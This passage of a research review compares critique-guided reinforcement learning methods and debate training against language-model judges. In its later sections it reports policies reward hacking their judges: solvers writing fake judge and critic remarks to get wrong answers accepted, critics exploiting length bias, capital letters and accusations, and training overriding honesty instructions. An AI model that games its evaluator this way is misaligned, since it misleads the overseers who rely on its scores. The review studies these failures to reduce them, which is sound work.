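The tests were five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of scientific and general questions. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, when GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques.

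| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 32.0 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.7 | 73.7 | not tested | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.3 | 28.4 | not tested | 34.4 |

(The Llama figures are averages of the eight published scores. The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match those scores.)

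Five supervised methods, including fine-tuning on correct refinements, did much worse. The best reached 35.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 59.5% on Qwen3-8B. Running GRPO first and then fine-tuning on refinements of the remaining failures gave 43.2% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, compared with 47.1% when both were done together. This suggests that it helps to add refinements while the policy is still learning from its own attempts.

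Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, whose score rose from 29.5% to 51.1%. On most of the tests it beat three published recipes that use only numerical rewards and train on about eleven times as many problems. One of those recipes did better on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

The critic doesn't need to be large. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 48.0% when trained with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to write them, compared with 47.1% using GPT-4o's critiques and 46.8% using those of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Tripling the length of GPT-4o's critiques to about 2,000 tokens lowered the score to 46.0%.

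The averages are less reliable than they look because small tests count as much as large ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO's average is 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO's. More than four fifths of that lead comes from solving nine more of the 40 problems on AMC 2023, a competition set, and two more of the 30 on AIME 2024. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Critique-GRPO scored slightly lower, at 77.8% against 78.4%. The paper also reports the best performance reached in each run, which adds some luck to every score.

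A second team, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), obtained a smaller gain from Critique-GRPO when they ran it as a baseline for their own method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They averaged eight attempts per problem, which reduces the noise.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 42.7% | 35.4% | 76.9% |
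| Qwen3-4B, Critique-GRPO | 45.7% | 35.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 55.1% | 38.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO | 55.5% | 37.9% | 77.6% |

Apart from one gain of 3 points for the smaller model, the two methods perform almost equally. This isn't an exact replication, because Huang and colleagues switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode and used verdicts based on the known answer instead of step-by-step critiques. They also had less reason to tune a rival method than its inventors did. In the original experiments, critiques giving a verdict with the answer beat Dr. GRPO by only 1.8 points on Qwen3-8B, so much of the disagreement may come from the type of critique.

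### Extra attempts and access to the answer

Critique-GRPO gives the policy more attempts at hard questions. The GRPO baseline drew eight responses per question, while Critique-GRPO drew seven and, if all of them failed, up to seven refinements. If the policy solves a question in 5% of its attempts, all seven responses will fail 70% of the time, and seven fresh attempts without any critique would include a correct one 30% of the time.

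A fair control would sample those fresh attempts, keep a correct one and train on it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control, but their bare-verdict runs are close to it, since the only feedback is that the attempt was wrong. These runs averaged 44.6% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 66.0% on Qwen3-8B, about two fifths of the way from Dr. GRPO's scores to the full method's, so a substantial part of the gain doesn't require an explanation of the error.

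The extra attempts seem to add little computation. Training took 245 GPU-hours instead of 240 for the first model and 315 instead of 296 for the second. These figures can't include the computation for GPT-4o's critiques, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

Step-by-step critiques led to correct answers on 55% of the persistently failed problems, compared with 7% for bare verdicts, and extra attempts can't explain the difference. But GPT-4o had the known answer in its prompt, so its critiques could reveal it. In the published example of a successful refinement, a problem about a sphere inside a cone, the critique ends with the correct cosine, 7/25. The refinement first derives that the tangent of half the angle is 1. The next line instead uses the correct value, 3/4, which nothing in the working supports, and arrives at 7/25.

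The answer checker would give this refinement full marks, so the update would raise the probability of all its tokens, including the contradiction. The policy would learn the answer to one problem along with a bad reasoning habit.

There is also evidence that the policy does more than copy answers from critiques. Giving it the correct answer in a short verdict helped it solve hardly more of the problems it had failed than telling it only "incorrect". This is surprising, since the policy only had to repeat the answer. It suggests that the reasoning in longer critiques helps, although a policy may also copy an answer more readily when it comes at the end of an argument. Accuracy also rose on the test problems, where the policy had no answer to copy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the successful refinements contain sound reasoning.

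The self-critique experiment gives a better idea of how much difference the known answer makes. Qwen3-8B critiqued its own responses, with or without that answer.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, own critiques without the answer | 66.1% |
| Critique-GRPO, own critiques with the answer | 68.1% |
| Critique-GRPO, GPT-4o's critiques with the answer | 68.3% |

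A stronger critic therefore added almost nothing once the model could see the answer. Removing the answer lowered the score by 2 points, nearly half of the lead over GRPO. Zhang and colleagues describe the run without the answer as free of external supervision, so the rewards presumably came from the model's own verdicts too. Some of the drop may therefore be due to wrong rewards rather than poorer critiques. In the abstract, they highlight a self-critique gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024, or five problems. The gain was 6.7 points on a measure that uses 32 attempts per problem.

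### Feedback from the whole group

Critique-GRPO refines each failed response separately, even though the other failures may contain useful parts of a solution. Huang and colleagues' method, GOLF, puts all the failed responses to a question and their critiques into a single prompt, from which the policy generates a new group of refinements. If one attempt sets up the right equation but makes an arithmetic error, and another calculates correctly from the wrong equation, a refinement can combine the right equation with correct arithmetic.

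When the initial group contains no success, GOLF replaces one of its failures with a correct refinement. With eight responses, the advantages are again −0.125 and 0.875. GOLF uses the same shaping function but applies it to a different quantity:

$$u=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{question})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{question and feedback})}.$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 given the question alone. If the feedback raised it to 0.5, $u$ is 0.1 and the token gets the maximum weight of 0.25. If the feedback made no difference, $u$ is 1 and the weight is 0.08. Critique-GRPO would give the token a weight of 0.22 in both cases. GOLF therefore gives more weight to tokens that the feedback made more likely, where the policy can learn from the feedback. GOLF doesn't clip the refinement's tokens, and its objective for the mixed group has no KL term either.

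GOLF also trains the policy to refine responses using the feedback. The refinements form a second group with its own advantages. On RefineBench, which tests how well models improve their own responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given a checklist passed 57.1% of cases after GOLF and 42.8% after ordinary GRPO.

GOLF beat both GRPO and Critique-GRPO on all three mathematics competition sets. With Qwen3-8B it reached 58.5% on AIME 2024, 41.7% on AIME 2025 and 80.7% on AMC 2023, 2 to 4 points above GRPO. Huang and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests, using a large Qwen model for both rewards and critiques and GPT-4o to grade the results. The table averages six scores from chat and writing benchmarks.

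| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, comparison with a reference response | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Nearly half of GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama comes from one score, a length-corrected win rate of 69.7% on AlpacaEval. GRPO scored 43.2% on that benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.7% advantage over GRPO that the paper reports elsewhere. GOLF's smaller lead on Qwen3-8B is probably more reliable.

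The ablations support using both sources of feedback. On open-ended tasks, removing the critiques reduced performance by 18.9%, while removing the other attempts reduced it by 12.2%. In mathematics, removing the other attempts had the larger effect, with a loss of 6.6% compared with 4.9% for the critiques. Adding refinements only to failing groups worked much better than adding them to every group.

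Huang and colleagues describe GOLF as about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO because it reached the same scores in fewer than half the training steps. But GOLF can generate twice as many responses per step, since it samples a full group of refinements as well as the initial group. Most of its advantage disappears when efficiency is measured by the number of responses generated.

### Training the critic instead

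Both methods use a critic that doesn't change during training, unless the policy criticises itself. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate critic and keeps the model that answers questions, called the *actor*, fixed. The critic is given the question and the actor's response but not the known answer, so it has to assess whether the response is right without a reference.

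Xi and colleagues found that rewarding a critique for the correctness of the actor's refined response produces critics that object too rarely. Suppose that 70% of the actor's original responses are right and the critic can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. If it approves everything, 70% stay right. If it objects to everything, and the actor then fixes 20% of its wrong responses but spoils 20% of its right ones, only 62% end up right. Such a critic therefore gets the highest average reward by never objecting. Rewarding the *change* in correctness has the same effect, because it only subtracts the correctness of the original response, which the critique can't affect.

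Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong response into a right one and 0.2 for leaving a right response right. In the example, approving everything now earns 0.14 on average and objecting to everything earns 0.17, so this reward favours aggressive critics, as they also observed. None of the three rewards made the critic better at judging both right and wrong responses.

Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ of 1 if its verdict matches the answer checker's and 0 otherwise. In the second, it maximises

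$$r_{\text{refine}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the actor's refinement is correct. The optimiser compares each critique with the average of others on the same response, much as GRPO does. Unlike Critique-GRPO, this method keeps a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. It holds the critic near its supervised starting point in the first stage and near the result of the first stage in the second, so that learning to give useful advice doesn't erode its ability to judge.

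On the MATH benchmark, the actor and the critic started from the same Qwen2.5 model. CTRL, an earlier method, uses GRPO to train the critic only on whether refinements succeed.

| Critic | 3B: final accuracy | 3B: correct verdicts | 7B: final accuracy | 7B: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
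| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The first row isn't a fair comparison, because the actor had only one attempt. But Xi and colleagues also report that sampling a response, a critique and a refinement worked better than sampling three times as many responses and taking the most common answer. The gains varied by task. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the critic raised the 7-billion-parameter actor's accuracy by only 2.4 points.

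Even the best critic in the table misjudges about one response in seven. When it received the correct verdicts and only had to give advice, the larger actor's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Critique-GRPO avoids such errors in its main experiments by checking every verdict against the known answer, which is possible only for questions that have one.

Both stages of Critique-RL contributed to accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy fell to 47.6% without the first stage and to 45.9% without the second. When Xi and colleagues removed both the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage, accuracy fell to 47.3% and correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. Because they removed the two together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the penalty.

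## Does adding a critic make the judge harder to exploit?

A critic can make a judge harder to exploit if the judge reads the critique before giving a score, but not if only the policy reads it. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and the method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

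### Help for the policy, or evidence for the judge

In Critique-GRPO and GOLF, the policy reads the critique and writes a refinement. This produces better responses to train on, but the scorer still determines which ones are reinforced, with the same errors as before. Those errors did little harm in the main Critique-GRPO experiments, because a program checked the answers. However, Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which a reward model writes the step-by-step critique and the critique's final verdict sets the reward.

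When one model supplies both the critique and the score, the critique can lead the policy towards answers that the model overrates. In the train-ticket example, the judge overrates long, confident answers. If the same model also writes the critique, it will probably criticise the accurate one-sentence answer for being too brief and not citing the fare conditions. The policy then adds an invented clause, the judge raises the score, and training reinforces the change as an improvement.

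Such critiques could also help the policy find rare exploits. Ordinary GRPO may take a long time to discover a feature that very few responses have. If the critique recommends that feature, most refinements might contain it. Critique-GRPO would then reinforce it strongly, with no KL penalty to limit the change.

Refinement can drift towards a scorer's errors even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model wrote essays, and the same model with a different prompt scored them and gave feedback for the next draft. Human raters scored the essays on the same criteria, and the researchers defined reward hacking as a significant gap between the two sets of scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the finding as self-refinement spontaneously hacking its own evaluator.

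No published experiment seems to have trained a model with critique-guided GRPO against an exploitable judge and checked the result with a more reliable measure. GOLF's runs on open-ended requests come closest, since one Qwen model supplied both scores and critiques, but the results were checked by GPT-4o, another language model. *ReCrit* (2026) uses Critique-GRPO as a baseline on scientific questions, but it tests whether a policy can use a critic's feedback to correct wrong answers without giving up right ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy after feedback was 41.7% for Critique-GRPO, 40.5% for GRPO and 51.5% for *ReCrit*'s own method.

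The alternative is to show the critique to the judge. If the critic points out that the fare conditions contain no such clause, the judge has a specific claim to check before it grades the answer. This is the idea behind *debate*, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. They hoped that a judge could supervise AI systems more capable than itself if those systems exposed each other's mistakes.

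### The Google DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which here means training against a language-model judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. When the judge solved the held-out problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon overtook it.

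The researchers knew the answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run. The judge never saw the answers, and the debate rewards did not depend on them.

The same policy played two roles, with a different prompt for each. The *solver* wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and the *critic* read that solution and wrote a critique. The policy reasoned privately before each turn, so the judge saw only the problem, the solution and the critique when deciding whether the final answer was right.

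The judge produced eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Apart from penalties for wrong formatting or excessive length, the two rewards added up to 1, so the critic could increase its reward only by reducing the solver's.

Each example trained the policy as either solver or critic, and about half of each batch went to each role. To train the solver, the policy wrote several solutions to a problem, each followed by a critique. To train the critic, it wrote one solution and several critiques of it.

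### Measuring the judge's accuracy

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of the judge, because a judge that accepts everything scores well when most solutions are right. Kenton and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

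Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge becomes too lenient during training:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 7 | 6 | 24 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |

Late in training, the judge still gets 72% of its verdicts right, but it accepts nine out of ten wrong answers. The MCC also falls if the judge starts to reject right answers, so it can be used to detect exploitation by the critic as well as by the solver. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge exploitation.

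### Peak accuracy and what came later

The table shows the solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training with the known answers shows roughly how well the policy could do with a reliable reward. The policy trained with a judge but no critic fell 4.67 points short of that level. Debate recovered 2.11 of those points, or about 45%, the figure Kenton and colleagues highlight. This percentage is fairly uncertain because the gap is small and they made only one run with the known answers. If the true peak for that run were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

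The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without it, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so preventing this decline may matter more than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy.

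Without a critic, the solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one published example, the judge accepted a wrong answer from a solver whose response included an invented critic who could find no flaws and an invented judge who praised the reasoning. In the problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one by one, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next, which gives $2^7=128$ orders. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive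 after some of the others have been typed.

When a critic was added to training, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one published debate, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming that three positive numbers could take certain values. The critic pointed out that the relevant cubic equation then has only one real root, so no such numbers exist, and the judge rejected the answer.

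The solver trained more slowly in the debate runs, which complicates the comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly should take longer to exploit a judge, even without a critic. They don't report a run without a critic at the lower learning rate, which would separate the two effects. Slower training may explain some of the delay, but it is unlikely to explain everything, since the debate runs had time to reach a higher peak and hold it.

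They also found that judge exploitation carried over easily to new problems. The gap between reward on training and held-out problems was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from known answers. They suggest that the same persuasive trick works on many problems, while a mathematical skill applies to fewer. If so, a few exploitable prompts could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

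Two simpler changes to the judging made matters worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster. When the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell faster.

### A weaker judge and another round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. A critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the reply had given no advantage.

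Despite these results, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used bold text, capital letters and accusations in its reply. The judge's verdicts still became more accurate with the reply, perhaps because the judge used some of the mathematical content, but both players were also learning to persuade by means other than mathematics.

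Training largely overrode the critic's instructions. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

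### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins regardless of what the solver writes, the reward no longer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

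The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The prompt stated the limit, and the program penalised any excess in proportion to its length. The critic's private reasoning had no limit, so the critic could still work through the mathematics at length. Training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

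Limiting critiques to 100 words means the critic can't always explain a subtle error. That is enough space to point out a wrong sign but may not be enough to explain a gap in a long proof, so the judge may accept a solution that a fuller critique would have exposed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

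Critics can exploit other kinds of reward too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the human reviewers' points the model covered, the model learned to write too many critiques. The researchers changed the measure to discourage this, but with longer training, the model learned to repeat the same critique. To prevent that, they had the program that compared the critiques check for repetition first.

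A word limit is a constraint on behaviour, and it works because the researchers knew which bias the critic was exploiting. A KL penalty might have been less effective against long critiques, since a chat model already writes long text and wouldn't have to diverge far to write more. The experiment can't settle this because Kenton and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning algorithm only as proprietary and report neither a KL penalty nor the policy's KL divergence. They mention constrained optimisation as an alternative and expect it to scale less well to more capable models, but they didn't test it. Nobody has yet compared a critic with the kind of penalty that helped Ackermann and colleagues, or combined the two.

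### When the critic exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems. Wells and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the policy, and the weaker of their two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With that judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate solutions than training with the known answers. These results came from a single random seed.

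But the judge became less reliable. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which can happen when right solutions still earn more than wrong ones on average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these figures to 30% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are right, correct verdicts fall from 84% to about 50%, but a right solution still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.60. Wells and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward, as GRPO does,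 which cancelled out the general drop in scores and left a difference that still favoured right answers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would accept some dishonesty from the critic for a similar reason. After training, they would discard the critic and use only the solver's first response, so the critiques matter only through their effect on the solver. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. But they regard their critic's use of capital letters and demands for a verdict as judge exploitation. They consider the content of its critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work.

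Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which their critic earned nothing for honesty and always had the last word. Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of task, arguing that the Qwen model could already solve and check most of the easier problems used in that experiment, which probably led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the policy still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising.

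Neither explanation seems sufficient. The critic in the Google DeepMind experiment was also not rewarded for honesty, and it had the last word in the two-turn version, yet the judge's MCC stayed stable. The word limit may matter more. A turn of 768 tokens can hold more than 500 words, several times the cap that Kenton and colleagues used, and their own critic exploited the judge when it had no cap. Repeating the experiment by Wells and colleagues with 100-word critiques would test this directly.

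### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Results from the research group Arcadia Alignment, which studied debate without training any models, suggest otherwise.

The researchers used best-of-*n* sampling as a less compute-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then select more strongly for solutions that convinced the judge, for critiques that changed its mind, or for both. On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reduced this problem, while selecting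 the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

The results may disagree because the methods differ. Best-of-*n* picks among responses the model already writes, so the solver can't develop a habit that works against a fixed critic on every question. Training can produce such a habit, but a critic that learns alongside the solver can respond to it. The Arcadia experiment also had only 28 questions in its main analysis, and the researchers say the experiment can't detect a small benefit from a better critic.

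The extra tokens used in debate don't explain all of the critic's benefit. When the researchers gave the solver the same number of extra tokens for thinking, debate still did better on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

How much a critic helps also depends on its ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate improved the verdicts only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further replies neither helped nor hurt. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds a mathematics test and reports that the judge must also be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

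A critic that recognises errors may still fail to convince the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and used the known answers in its reward. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward instead depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

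Attempts to train debaters have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain in accuracy after previous work had found no significant one, but its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train a related form of debate on long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

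No other team appears to have repeated the Google DeepMind experiment. The experiment also doesn't show what effect a critic would have on open-ended requests, where developers most need a judge. In mathematics, a sound objection identifies a step that the judge can check, but a complaint about an essay's tone or balance may be persuasive without being right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger language model as the gold measure for such tasks. The invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which is a reason to include human ratings too.
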